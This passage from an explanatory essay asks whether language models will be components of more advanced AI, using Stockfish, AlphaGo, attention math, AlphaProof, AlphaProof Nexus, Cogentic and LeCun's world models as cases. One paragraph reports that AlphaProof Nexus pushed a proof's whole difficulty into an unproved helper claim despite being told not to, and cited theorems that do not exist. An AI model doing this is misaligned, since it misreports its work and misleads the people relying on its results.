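Tying the term to the transformer has the opposite problem, because the claim could then fail because of a technical change that people outside the field wouldn't notice. Developers keep changing the design, and people still call the results language models.

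*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) uses the term "system boundary" for the choice between treating the network as the system and treating the whole product as the system. Drawing the boundary around the whole product gives odd results for the subset claim. For example, a 2035 system that kept today's harness and replaced the network would contain most of today's product but none of what makes it intelligent.

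The most useful definition of a language model is a network trained mainly to predict text, whatever its internal design. Under this definition the claim can be proved false, but not merely by a change of layers. The 2035 machine would be a borderline case, and whether it counted would depend on how much of its training was on text.

### Five relations between an old model and a new one

"Part of" is as vague as "language model". An earlier model can be related to a later AI in at least five ways, each with its own test.

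| Relation | Test | Precedent | Is the earlier model a subset? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | Taking it out of the running system lowers performance | The neural network in the chess engine Stockfish | Yes |
| Special case | Under some setting, the later design computes exactly what the earlier one does | Linear attention, within its gated version | The design is, but the trained model may not be |
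| Inherited weights | Training began from the earlier model's parameters, and random ones would have given a worse result for the same cost | AlphaGo's move-choosing network, which began by imitating people | Arguably |
| Discarded aid | Deleting it after training changes nothing, but the successor would have been worse or later without it | AlphaGo's training on human games, which AlphaGo Zero dropped | No |
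| Replacement | The successor has none of its parts or parameters and didn't learn from it | Phrase-based translation programs | No |

A later AI could have several of these relations to language models at once. For example, it might use one language model as it works and have been trained on text that another wrote.

### Taking the neural network out of Stockfish

A chess engine mainly consists of a search, which explores possible moves and replies, and an evaluator, which scores how good each position the search reaches is. Until August 2020, the evaluator in Stockfish, a free engine stronger than any human, was a formula that experts had written by hand from chess concepts. The developers then added a small neural network to do the same job, kept the search the same, and let users switch between the two evaluators.

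Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports 60,000 fast games between the versions. The one with the network won 24,193, drew 27,264 and lost 8,543. Counting a draw as half a point, its share of the points was

$$s=\frac{24{,}193+\tfrac12\times 27{,}264}{60{,}000}\approx 0.630$$

Chess players express such results as a difference in Elo rating:

$$400\,\log_{10}\frac{s}{1-s}\approx 93\text{ points}$$

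In 40,000 games with twice the thinking time and eight processor threads, the difference was 89 points. The developers changed only one part, so the test isolates that part's effect about as well as a test can.

The test needs something to put in the part's place. In 2020, an engine without its network could go back to the formula. According to a copy of the project's wiki on Lichess, the developers deleted the formula from the code in August 2023, when it was about 250 Elo points weaker than the network. (An engine with a 250-point advantage scores about 81% in games.) Since version 16.1, the first release without the formula, Stockfish has relied entirely on neural networks to evaluate positions. Removing them now would leave an engine that cannot play sensibly, which shows that the engine depends on them but not how good they are. Likewise, an agent's harness does nothing without a language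 model, so swapping in a weaker model or a simpler program is a more informative test.

A component can also pass the test without being the most important part. AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind built in 2017 to play the board game Go, also combines a network with a search. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, rated it at 5,185 Elo points with both and 3,055 with the network alone. The network alone was slightly weaker than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the European champion in 2015. Describing AlphaGo Zero as "a neural network that plays Go" would leave out the search, which added more than 2,000 points.

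A part can also be essential to one system and unnecessary in another that does the same job. Sunehag describes a transformer that plays chess strongly without searching, because it was trained on the values that a chess engine's search had assigned to moves. Even if a test shows that some future AI needs its language model, its developers may still be able to build a successor that works without one.

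### What AlphaGo Zero dropped

Quanta Magazine (2017) reports that researchers trained the first versions of AlphaGo to imitate the moves in 100,000 games by top amateurs, and then had them play against themselves. The network that proposed moves went through both stages, so reinforcement learning started from the parameters it had learned by imitation. Today's reasoning models start from a base model in much the same way.

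AlphaGo Zero started from random parameters and the rules of the game. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won all 100 games against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same algorithm and architecture but also used human data.

To test how much the human games helped, Silver and colleagues trained a second network of the same design to predict experts' moves. It was stronger at first, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. The second network remained better at predicting what a human would play.

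By analogy, human text could be a temporary aid, and a later AI could learn to reason without predicting what people write. But learning without human examples is unusually easy in Go, because every game has a winner even when both players move at random, so the program can learn from the first game. If a network with random parameters is used to write proofs, it will produce gibberish every time, and reinforcement learning will have no successes to build on. The AlphaGo precedent therefore applies best where beginners sometimes succeed by luck and a rule decides who succeeded, and it is weak evidence about a field like law.

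AlphaGo Zero is also an imperfect example of a discarded aid, because it took no games or parameters from its predecessors. They helped mainly by showing the researchers that a network and a search work well together. Stockfish is a better example. Its notes on version 18 describe training its networks on over 100 billion positions evaluated by another engine, Leela Chess Zero. Those evaluations contributed a good deal to Stockfish, but the program that people download does not include Leela. An AI could likewise learn from proofs written by today's language models, and it might contain no language model itself.

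### Attention, a part that became the whole

Translation software shows how quickly a component can take over. In the early 2010s the standard programs translated phrase by phrase and consisted of many small parts that developers tuned separately. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, describe how neural networks were added to these programs to score pairs of phrases or re-rank candidate translations. The networks, which were components by the removal test, helped the old programs set new records.

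Bahdanau and colleagues then used a single network for the whole job. On sentences without unfamiliar words, it scored 36.15 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while Moses, a standard phrase-based program, scored 35.63. Moses, which had also learned from an extra 418 million words of text, still led on the full test by 33.30 to 28.45. But the lead didn't last, and in 2017 *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues) compared its system only with earlier neural networks. Researchers had kept the example translations and the scoring method but dropped the phrase-based machinery.

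Attention itself has a similar history. The neural translators of 2014 were recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and update a fixed-size list of numbers, called the state. The network wrote its translation from the final state, so a long sentence had to fit into the same space as a short one. Bahdanau and colleagues kept the recurrent network but saved its state at every word. For each word of the translation, the network took a weighted average of all the saved states, with new weights each time. This method, called attention, raised the translation score from 17.82 to 26.75 for networks trained on sentences of up to 50 words.

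Three years later, Vaswani and colleagues noted that nearly everyone was using attention together with a recurrent network. They removed the recurrent network, kept the attention, and called the result the transformer. A recurrent network must process words in order, which makes training slow, while attention can process them all at once. The transformer scored 28.4 on English–German translation, more than two points above the best earlier result, and took less computation to train.

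In 2014, it would have been reasonable to predict that attention would become a useful part of future recurrent networks. It did, briefly, but then attention made recurrence unnecessary. A language model inside a larger system could likewise make the other parts unnecessary if it learned to do their work. The subset claim would then be false because language models could do more than the claim implies.

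### Attention without its softmax

The special case is easiest to see in mathematics. For each token, an attention layer computes three short lists of numbers, or vectors. The key $k$ describes the token for matching, the value $v$ holds the content it can pass on, and the query $q$ describes what the layer needs at that position. The output at position $t$ is a weighted average of the values so far:

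$$o_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\frac{e^{q_t\cdot k_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{t}e^{q_t\cdot k_j}}\,v_i$$

The dot product $q_t\cdot k_i$ measures how well token $i$ matches the query. Softmax turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1 by taking their exponentials and dividing each by the total. In practice, the layer scales the scores down first. It has to keep every earlier key and value, so its memory use grows with the length of the text.

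Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020), in *Transformers are RNNs*, showed what happens without the softmax. (RNN stands for recurrent neural network.) In the simplest version, the weights are just the scores. Since $(q\cdot k)\,v$ equals $(v k^{\top})\,q$, we can take the query out of the sum. Here $vk^{\top}$ is a grid of numbers, with each entry of $v$ multiplied by each entry of $k$. In the notation of *SinkState* (2026), the layer becomes

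$$H_t=H_{t-1}+v_t k_t^{\top},\qquad y_t=H_t q_t$$

This is a recurrent network. The state $H_t$ stays the same size, each token adds one grid to it, and the output is the state applied to the query.

Two steps with vectors of length two show the whole mechanism. The state starts at zero. The first token has key $(1,0)$, value $(2,1)$ and query $(1,1)$:

$$H_1=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad y_1=H_1\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

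The second token has key $(0,1)$, value $(0,3)$ and query $(2,1)$:

$$H_2=H_1+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\1&3\end{pmatrix},\qquad y_2=H_2\begin{pmatrix}2\\1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4\\5\end{pmatrix}$$

We can check this by going back to both tokens. The second query scores 2 against the first key and 1 against the second, so the output is $2\times(2,1)+1\times(0,3)=(4,5)$. Both methods always give exactly the same output, but the recurrent version computes it without going back to old tokens.

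The price is that old tokens can blur together. A third token with key $(1,1)$ and value $(5,0)$ would change the state to

$$H_3=\begin{pmatrix}7&5\\1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The query $(1,0)$ now returns $(7,1)$ instead of the first token's value, $(2,1)$, because the new key overlaps with the old one. With vectors of length two, at most two keys can avoid overlapping with each other.

Ordinary attention can avoid much of this because softmax can concentrate its weights. With the two original tokens and the query $(2,1)$, softmax gives them weights of 73% and 27%, close to the 67% and 33% we get by dividing the linear scores by their total. If the query is five times as long, softmax puts 99.3% of the weight on the first token, while the linear weights stay the same.

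Katharopoulos and colleagues point out that we could, in theory, write softmax attention as a recurrence too. When $q$ and $k$ are single numbers, the exponential is

$$e^{qk}=1+qk+\frac{q^2k^2}{2}+\frac{q^3k^3}{6}+\cdots$$

Each term is a function of $q$ times a function of $k$, so the query can be moved out of the sum. But there are infinitely many terms, so the state would have to be infinitely large. Their title is therefore exactly true of transformers without softmax, but true of standard transformers only with unlimited memory.

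The difference in memory is large in practice. *A Provable Expressiveness Hierarchy in Hybrid Linear-Full Attention* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that one head of linear attention (one copy of the mechanism) with vectors of length $d$ is a recurrent network with a state of $d^2+d$ numbers. The extra $d$ numbers hold the running total for the division. For $d=128$, the state has 16,512 numbers. A softmax head of the same size stores 256 numbers for every token, so it stores more than the linear head from the 65th token onward and holds 25.6 million numbers after 100,000 tokens.

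Later designs let the layer forget. Gated linear attention multiplies the old state by a number $\alpha_t$ before adding the new token:

$$H_t=\alpha_t H_{t-1}+v_t k_t^{\top}$$

With $\alpha_2=0.5$ in the example, the first token counts half as much and the output is $(2,4)$. With $\alpha_t=1$ at every step, we get plain linear attention back. (*SinkState* keeps $\alpha_t$ strictly below 1, in which case the gated version can come as close to the plain one as we like.)

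This is the only one of the five relations that is a subset in the mathematical sense. A design with adjustable parameters defines a set of functions, one for each setting, and every function in the earlier design's set is also in the later one's. But this relation is easy to satisfy. Every language model is also a special case of a computer program, and we learn little about the future of AI from that.

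### Why skills may not come along

Even if a new design can compute everything the old one could, training may not find the same function. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained small language models that differed mainly in their attention. DeltaNet, one of the linear versions, partly overwrites what the state holds for a key before it adds the new value. Each model read a passage and then predicted it a second time, with the correct earlier words supplied at each step. On passages of 2,048 tokens, the softmax model got 95.4% of the tokens right and DeltaNet got 56%. At 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet did hardly better than if it had never seen the passage. (The softmax model fell to 33% there, because the copy ran past the length it had trained on.)

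DeltaNet had enough memory for the task, since it got 99.8% right at 4,096 tokens after some training on copying. Ordinary training hadn't taught it to copy, probably because copying rarely helps predict ordinary text. Lindqvist and Orvieto estimate that recalling a rare pair of tokens from earlier in the text could help predict only about 1.7% of tokens. When they repeated some sentences in the training text and gave more weight to predictions that benefit from distant context, the linear models caught up with an ordinary softmax model at long-distance recall but became slightly worse at predicting text in general.

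The loss of skill also varies by task. When Katharopoulos and colleagues replaced softmax with linear attention, their network generated handwritten digits almost as well as before and more than 300 times as fast. In speech recognition, the same change raised the error rate from 5.12% to 8.08%.

Ye and colleagues prove that some differences are more than a matter of training. Their task is a chain of lookups in which each answer determines the next question. Three layers of full softmax attention can solve a short version of it, but one full layer followed by 4,096 linear layers cannot. That sounds devastating for linear attention until one reads the condition on the length $n$ of the prompt. For this version of the task, the theorem requires

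$$H\,d\,p\le n^{1/1024}$$

where $H$ is the number of heads, $d$ their size and $p$ the number of bits per number. A tiny model with 8 heads of size 64 and 16-bit numbers has $Hdp=8{,}192$, so the theorem applies only to prompts of more than $10^{4000}$ tokens. It shows that the designs differ in principle. Ye and colleagues themselves say that the practical implications need testing.

Many developers now use both kinds of layer in one model. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) lists Jamba, Nemotron-H, MiniMax-01 and Qwen3.5 as examples, and explains that these hybrids keep some full attention because a fixed-size state can limit precise recall. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) found that when a hybrid retrieves something from earlier in the text, the linear layers build the query and the softmax layers use it. *Multilinguality in Hybrid Attention LLMs*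 (2026) cites evidence that a mixture can be more expressive than either kind alone. This is compatible with Ye and colleagues' theorem, which concerns one task and hybrids with very few full-attention layers.

One of the largest hybrids is Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. It uses three recurrent layers for every layer of full attention, according to the company's July announcement in 华尔街见闻's *Kimi K3开放日*. Raschka (2026), in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, considers it essentially a scaled-up version of the earlier Kimi Linear. Vaswani and colleagues dropped recurrence in 2017, but nine years later most of the attention layers in a leading open model used it again, which is a reason to be careful about declaring any design a dead end.

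### Starting from a trained model's parameters

If developers build a successor by continuing to train a language model, the successor inherits its parameters. This is easiest when the design stays the same, as when a base model becomes a reasoning model. Changing the design takes more work. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) describes a method for converting a trained softmax model into a hybrid of linear and full-attention layers. The developers first train new linear layers to produce the same internal numbers as the layers they will replace. They then choose which full-attention layers to keep, train the hybrid to imitate the original model or a stronger one, and finally train it on long texts.

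A model that starts with another model's parameters may not keep its skills, even if the two share a design. Lindqvist and Orvieto's copying model started with the parameters of a pretrained DeltaNet. After it learned to copy, its accuracy at predicting text it had not already seen fell from 49.4% to 22.4%. A later AI could likewise be built from a language model and lose much of what made the original useful.

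One way to test whether a language model is still part of a successor trained from its parameters is to train a second successor from random parameters at the same total cost, including the cost of training the original model. This is a better test than comparing parameters, since further training can change all of them slightly. If the second successor is just as good, the developers could have achieved the same result without the language model. If it is worse, and the first successor can still do what the language model could, it is fair to call the language model part of the first successor, even though nobody could remove it.

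## Systems in which a language model is already one part

Several working systems combine a language model with other parts, so researchers can already apply the removal test to them. In most of these systems, the language model generates proposals and another part evaluates them. The best tests come from mathematics, where researchers have removed or simplified most of the parts around the model.

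### AlphaProof: a language model, a search and a checker

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a system Google DeepMind built to prove theorems in Lean. A network with 3 billion parameters suggests the next step of a proof, called a tactic, and estimates how many more steps the proof needs. A tree search explores the suggestions, mostly the promising ones. Lean runs each tactic and returns what remains to be proved.

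Suppose the theorem is that for any $n$ there is a larger prime. The network might suggest letting $p$ be the smallest prime factor of $n!+1$. The search then has to prove both that $p$ is prime and that $p$ is larger than $n$. If one goal takes a single tactic and the other takes five, AlphaProof values the position at −5 rather than −6, because it counts only the longest branch. This scoring favors splitting problems into parts of similar difficulty.

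AlphaProof's network counts as a language model if the term means a network trained mainly to predict text. It first learned to predict about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then to imitate 300,000 steps from human Lean proofs. It then went through reinforcement learning on about 80 million formal problems, which a second language model, based on Gemini, had produced from about a million problems in ordinary language. AlphaProof needed this second model for training, but doesn't need it to prove a theorem that is already stated in Lean.

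At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a specialised geometry program solved a fourth. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one point short of a gold medal. People had to translate the problems into Lean, and each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days.

The table shows the share of problems AlphaProof solved with different amounts of computation per problem, which is the closest thing to a removal test. In the last two rows, AlphaProof also trained on variants of the problem it was trying to solve.

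| Average computation per problem | Past Olympiad problems | Putnam problems (undergraduate competition) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes on one Google AI chip | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 hours on one chip | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 chip-days, with practice | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 chip-days, with practice | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Searching 360 times as long raised the share of problems AlphaProof solved by only 10 to 12 percentage points. Training had a larger effect because it reduced how much search AlphaProof needed. The finished network solved about 30% of past Olympiad problems with 300 search steps. Earlier versions could not match that even with far more steps, because they relied on search for some of what the finished network had learned to do.

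### What a checker adds

Lean is harder to do without. A model that proves a theorem in one of every 100 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 300. But on average 297 of those 300 attempts are wrong, so someone who can't tell which are correct and picks one at random has a 1% chance of being right. Lean rejects all the wrong ones, which raises the chance of ending up with a correct proof to about 95%.

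A weaker checker removes much of the benefit. Suppose a reviewer approves every correct proof but also 5% of the wrong ones. About 15 wrong proofs get through along with the 3 correct ones, so an approved proof has a one in six chance of being right. If three reviewers who err independently must all approve a proof, almost no wrong ones get through, and an approved proof is about 99% likely to be right. But if all three make the same mistakes, they are no better than one, which is a serious worry when they are copies of one language model.

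The attempts may not be independent either. More attempts help only on problems where the model can sometimes find the right idea. Suppose it has a 10% chance per attempt on one problem in ten and no chance on the other nine. Its average success rate is still 1%, but after 300 attempts it will have solved about 10% of the problems, instead of the 95% expected if it had an independent 1% chance per attempt on every problem.

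A software error during review could also cause a correct proof to be rejected. *Viva La Vida* (2026) describes a system in which three language models judged a claimed proof. Two found real flaws, and the third returned a software error. The system recorded the error as a rejection, so the verdict looked unanimous. This did no harm because the proof was wrong.

With a formal checker, such faults only waste effort. The agents in *ShannonProver* (2026), a system for proofs in cryptography, choose the steps but don't decide whether a proof is valid, so their errors cannot get an invalid proof accepted. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that people still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches what they intended. One AI system produced a short disproof of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous theorem, because somebody had left a condition out of the Lean version.

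### AlphaEvolve and gradual scores

AlphaEvolve, also from Google DeepMind, writes programs instead of proofs. It combines code written by language models with evolutionary computation (*AlphaEvolve*, 2025). A person supplies a starting program and a way to score programs. Language models suggest changes, the system runs and scores the new programs, and the better ones become examples for later suggestions.

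AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 grids of numbers. The school method takes 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2×2 grids with 7 multiplications instead of 8, and applying it twice multiplies 4×4 grids with $7\times 7=49$. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 when the entries are complex numbers, which broke a 56-year-old record. Weights & Biases' *Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve automates code discovery and breaks new math records* reports that it matched or beat the best known solutions in 95% of cases on more than 50 problems; most of these were matches.

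Google DeepMind also tested AlphaEvolve with parts removed, on matrix multiplication and a geometry problem. With the models of 2025, results got worse without the evolutionary loop, and also when a small language model wrote all the code.

Evolution works well here because scores can improve a little at a time. A program that needs 50 multiplications is worth keeping as a step towards one that needs 48. But Lean rejects any proof with a gap, so it provides no intermediate scores to guide evolution.

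### Taking AlphaProof out of its own successor

AlphaProof Nexus, from May 2026, is meant to avoid that problem. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes four versions of it. In the basic one, copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro write Lean proofs and revise them when Lean reports errors. The second version can also call AlphaProof. The third adds to the basic version a shared population of unfinished proofs, like the population of programs in AlphaEvolve, and a cheaper model ranks the proofs by how plausible, clear and novel they look. The full version has both additions.

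One of its problems concerns the sums formed by adding a number whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 to a number whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1. Paul Erdős and others had asked whether, in a certain sense, these sums make up a positive share of all whole numbers. In a published example, Gemini guessed that they don't and broke the proof into smaller claims. AlphaProof proved all but one. Gemini split the remaining claim into three, and AlphaProof proved those too.

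The full version solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems and 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS). The team then ran the simpler versions on those nine Erdős problems. The basic version also solved all nine, but it cost more on the harder ones. This comparison favours the full version, because the team used only problems that version had already solved. It still shows that AlphaProof and evolution saved money on these problems but were not essential to solving them.

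Lean remained essential because the full version made errors that a human reader might have missed in a long proof. When it failed, it often put the whole difficulty into a helper claim that it left unproved, even after the team told it not to. It also relied on theorems from the literature that turned out not to exist.

### Cogentic and the Cohen–Lenstra result

On December 2, 2026, Google DeepMind released a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. Ordinary whole numbers factor into primes in only one way, but this fails in some larger number systems. If we allow numbers of the form $a+b\sqrt{-5}$, for instance, then

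$$6=2\times 3=(1+\sqrt{-5})(1-\sqrt{-5})$$

Each such system has a "class group" that measures how badly unique factorisation fails. According to the new theorem, the number of elements $x$ of this group that satisfy $5x=0$ averages exactly 2 over all the systems built from square roots of negative numbers. This number is always a power of 5 (1, 5, 25 and so on), so the average would be 2 if, say, a quarter of the systems had 5 such elements and the rest had 1. In 1971, mathematicians proved the version with 3 in place of 5.

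凤凰网's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) describes the system, Cogentic, which runs on an internal version of Gemini 4. A scheduler splits the problem into several directions, but it must not offer mathematical opinions or favour a direction. Separate provers explore the directions in parallel. Some reviewers try to refute each draft individually, while others compare drafts to look for shared blind spots. If a draft fails, Cogentic records the dead ends in a permanent ledger, along with any intermediate results that pass another check. A final stage translates the finished proof into Lean.

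The key step replaces the condition $5x=0$ with two simpler ones:

$$2x=y\quad\text{and}\quad 2y=-x$$

Together, the conditions give $4x=-x$, so $5x=0$. Each condition is about as complicated as $3x=0$, the case people already understood. Cogentic reached the theorem in three stages, showing first that the average grows at most very slowly, then that it stays bounded, and finally that it equals 2.

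The human collaborator was Carlo Pagano, a number theorist. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) describes the system as working under Pagano's guidance, while 凤凰网 emphasises that Pagano worked out the central idea from a proof Cogentic had already completed. These accounts can both be true, since the team pushed Cogentic from a bounded average to the exact value, and Pagano later turned the idea into a general method and gave it back to the agents, leading to a second paper. A separate agent, Aletheia 2, used the same idea to improve a bound for 7.

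The first theorem might well have appeared without Pagano, but the second paper probably wouldn't have. A week earlier, Cogentic had written six papers from the problem statements alone, without a mathematician, according to 杨 (2026) in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论*. One of them gives the first improvement since 1992 in the proven time limit for factoring large numbers with a randomised method, although the method is far too slow to use.

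Neither account of the Cohen–Lenstra work compares Cogentic with a single copy of Gemini 4 given the same budget. It is therefore unclear how much the ledger and the two kinds of reviewer contributed, though they are sensible answers to the problems in the arithmetic above.

### Physical Superintelligence and the Aaronson–Ambainis proof

The same gap affects the November proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture. The conjecture concerns polynomials whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose values lie between 0 and 1. If such a polynomial has low degree and its value varies a fair amount, at least one input must noticeably influence it. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that the proof rules out a kind of quantum speed-up on random inputs that most researchers already doubted.

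The company PSI's own account, *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), credits the proof to an in-house research system that ran copies of a non-public Anthropic model. The copies studied earlier results, proposed approaches and checked intermediate steps, and Lean checked the proof. The system had a full proof on the third day and then improved it twice.

Here one company trained the language model and another built the rest, so the model is clearly a component. It is harder to tell whether PSI's additions mattered, or whether the same model would have found the proof in a plain loop with Lean. Anyone with access to the model could test this by running it in such a loop for three days.

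### Robots and proteins

Outside mathematics, the parts that work with the language model often have to deal with the physical world. Yuan, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards General Embodied Intelligence* that models trained only on text struggle to turn abstract instructions into movements. Robot builders therefore often start with a vision-language model, which handles images as well as text, and train it further on recordings of robots until it can output movements.

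In the first version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, from 2025, a large model derived from Gemini ran in a data centre, and a small decoder on the robot turned its output into rapid motor commands. Version 1.5 split the work between two models, one to plan the task and the other to carry out each step.

The relevant test for such a system is whether the inherited parameters help. Google DeepMind ran this test in 2023 with an earlier robot model, RT-2. Versions that started from a pretrained vision-language model did far better than one that started from random parameters and was trained on robot data, which did very badly. The versions did not all get the same total amount of training, but robot recordings are so scarce that more training might not have helped the weaker one much. What the network learned from text and pictures is part of the robot's ability, even though nobody could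 remove it as a separate component.

Protein design has a different mix of parts. In November, OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) that its general models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code. Specialised biology models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates, and a laboratory tested whether the proteins bound to their targets. About 11% of the designs did. If every design had that chance independently, testing 26 of them would give a 95% chance of at least one success:

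$$1-0.89^{26}\approx 95\%$$

Candidates have to be tested in the laboratory, which is much slower and more expensive than checking a proof in Lean. This makes the specialised models more valuable, because choosing good candidates reduces the number of experiments needed.

### General models with very little around them

Much of the machinery built around language models may be temporary. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) reports that DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician", a workbench of agents, scored 48% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, the best result among the systems compared. By September, GPT-6 Astra, a general model, had scored 97.6% on a revised version of that tier.

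Matrix multiplication changed just as quickly. The number of steps needed to multiply large $n\times n$ grids grows roughly as $n^\omega$, and mathematicians compare methods by the exponent $\omega$. Applying AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method repeatedly gives an exponent of 2.79, against 2.81 for Strassen's method. Other methods had already reached about 2.37, so AlphaEvolve's record was for small grids only. One of the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI's model produced, mostly from single prompts, lowered the exponent to 9/4, or 2.25. In November, OpenAI's AI proved that no method can do better, as Aaronson (2026) recounts in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*.

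In *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), Epoch AI tested general models on the same 492 OEIS conjectures that AlphaProof Nexus had attempted. The models had a command line, a text editor and a display of the remaining budget. Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of the conjectures, or 30%, while AlphaProof Nexus had resolved 9% at a similar cost per success. On a sample of 100 conjectures, a more elaborate agent with subagents and a memory made no difference, and neither did access to 476,000 papers.

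But Opus 4.8 came out about three months after the Gemini model inside AlphaProof Nexus, so the newer model may explain much of that gap. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) dealt with this by comparing systems that use the same model. The paper's own system, also called h1, lets one model edit a Lean file, shows it Lean's errors, and repeats this until the proof passes or the money runs out.

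With Gemini 3.1 Pro, h1 succeeded in 82.5% of attempts on five open Erdős problems, at an average of $121 per success. The full AlphaProof Nexus, using the same model, succeeded in 76%, at an average of $317 per success. To solve a problem from the 2025 Putnam competition, an earlier team had needed a hand-designed group of agents, a hint from GPT-5.2 and a budget of $1,000. GPT-5.2 solved the same problem alone in h1 for about $82.

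The simple loop did not always win. The full AlphaProof Nexus solved the Erdős problem about base-3 and base-4 digits, while all 16 of h1's attempts ended when Lean timed out. On a set of 23 advanced theorems, a specialised workflow solved 10 and h1 solved 9 when both used Claude Opus 4.7. When Moalla and colleagues switched h1 to the next version, Opus 4.8, it solved 13. The workflow might have improved with the new model too, so this shows only that waiting for a better model was another way to close the gap.

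The simple loop is also limited in scale, since h1 works on a single file. Moalla and colleagues point out that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result took about 10,000 agents, which exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours. They would still let such agents organise themselves instead of fixing a hierarchy in advance.

### Which parts are likely to last

Even h1 performs considerably worse when researchers remove some of its parts. Each row of the table compares systems that use the same language model.

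| Part removed or replaced | Test | Solved with it | Solved without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for searching Lean's library and testing fragments of a proof | 100 Putnam problems | 69 | 49 |
| The same tools | 100 advanced algebra problems | 63 | 49 |
| A summary of progress between rounds | 672 Putnam problems | 598 | 554 |
| The loop that forces checks and new attempts | 100 advanced algebra problems | 83 | 73 |

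The search tools let the model look things up, and any one of them recovers most of the loss. The last two parts keep it working and help it remember what it has tried. None of these parts contains a method for proving anything, whereas the parts left out of h1 mostly contain somebody's idea of how to find a proof, such as when to split a problem or which unfinished attempt to pursue.

Further training can teach a model to split problems well, and probably to persist and keep good notes. It cannot give the model today's version of a library or the result of an experiment that nobody has run. A model could learn to predict Lean's verdict, but if its predictions were wrong even 1% of the time, it would let through as many wrong proofs as correct ones in the earlier example. Parts that provide outside information or a strict check therefore seem likely to last longer than parts that provide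 strategy.

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, disagree, and argue that systems of specialised agents have a lasting mathematical advantage. A task with $D$ independent features is hard to learn from examples, because the error shrinks only as $N^{-1/D}$ with $N$ examples. If the task splits into $K$ kinds, each with at most $d$ features, and a router sends every case to the right specialist, then

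$$\frac{\text{error of the specialists}}{\text{error of the single model}}\approx K\,N^{1/D-1/d}$$

With 100 million examples, 20 features in total, and 10 kinds of task with 4 features each, the specialists make about a quarter of the error.

The formula assumes that the single model cannot learn the split and that the router makes almost no mistakes. The first assumption is doubtful because a large network can learn to treat different kinds of input differently. The agents in Cogentic and in AlphaProof Nexus's basic version are also mostly copies of one general model with different instructions, rather than specialists trained on separate data. AlphaProof is a specialist, but a general model has already made it optional on the problems where researchers compared them.

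A general model attached to Lean is part of a larger system, but nearly all the reasoning happens inside the model. The claim that language models are a subset of a more advanced AI is more interesting if the other parts also do some of the reasoning, as the specialised models in OpenAI's protein work may. OpenAI could test this by repeating the design work without those models and seeing how far the 11% falls.

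## Proposed successors, and whether they would contain a language model

In today's composite systems, a language model does most of the reasoning, and the other parts mostly check its work or supply facts. Researchers disagree about whether a more advanced AI would keep that arrangement. The best-known critic is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for research on neural networks. Brown University (2026) quotes him calling the industry's bet that language models will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". He left Meta in late 2025 and started AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion, according to IBM.

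### LeCun's alternative: predicting an abstract state

LeCun wants AI to have a world model, which takes the current state of the world and a possible action and predicts the next state. One way to build this is to predict the next frame of a video, much as a language model predicts the next token. LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*, discuss why LeCun thinks this fails. A language model can give every token in its vocabulary a probability because the list is finite and fairly short. But even a grey image of 64 × 64 pixels with 256 shades has

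$$256^{4096}\approx 10^{9864}$$

possible versions. Many of the differences are details such as the exact position of each leaf on a tree, which nobody could predict from the previous frame and a robot rarely needs. LeCun would train a network to drop those details and predict the rest. The ideal gas law does something similar, since it predicts pressure without tracking any molecules.

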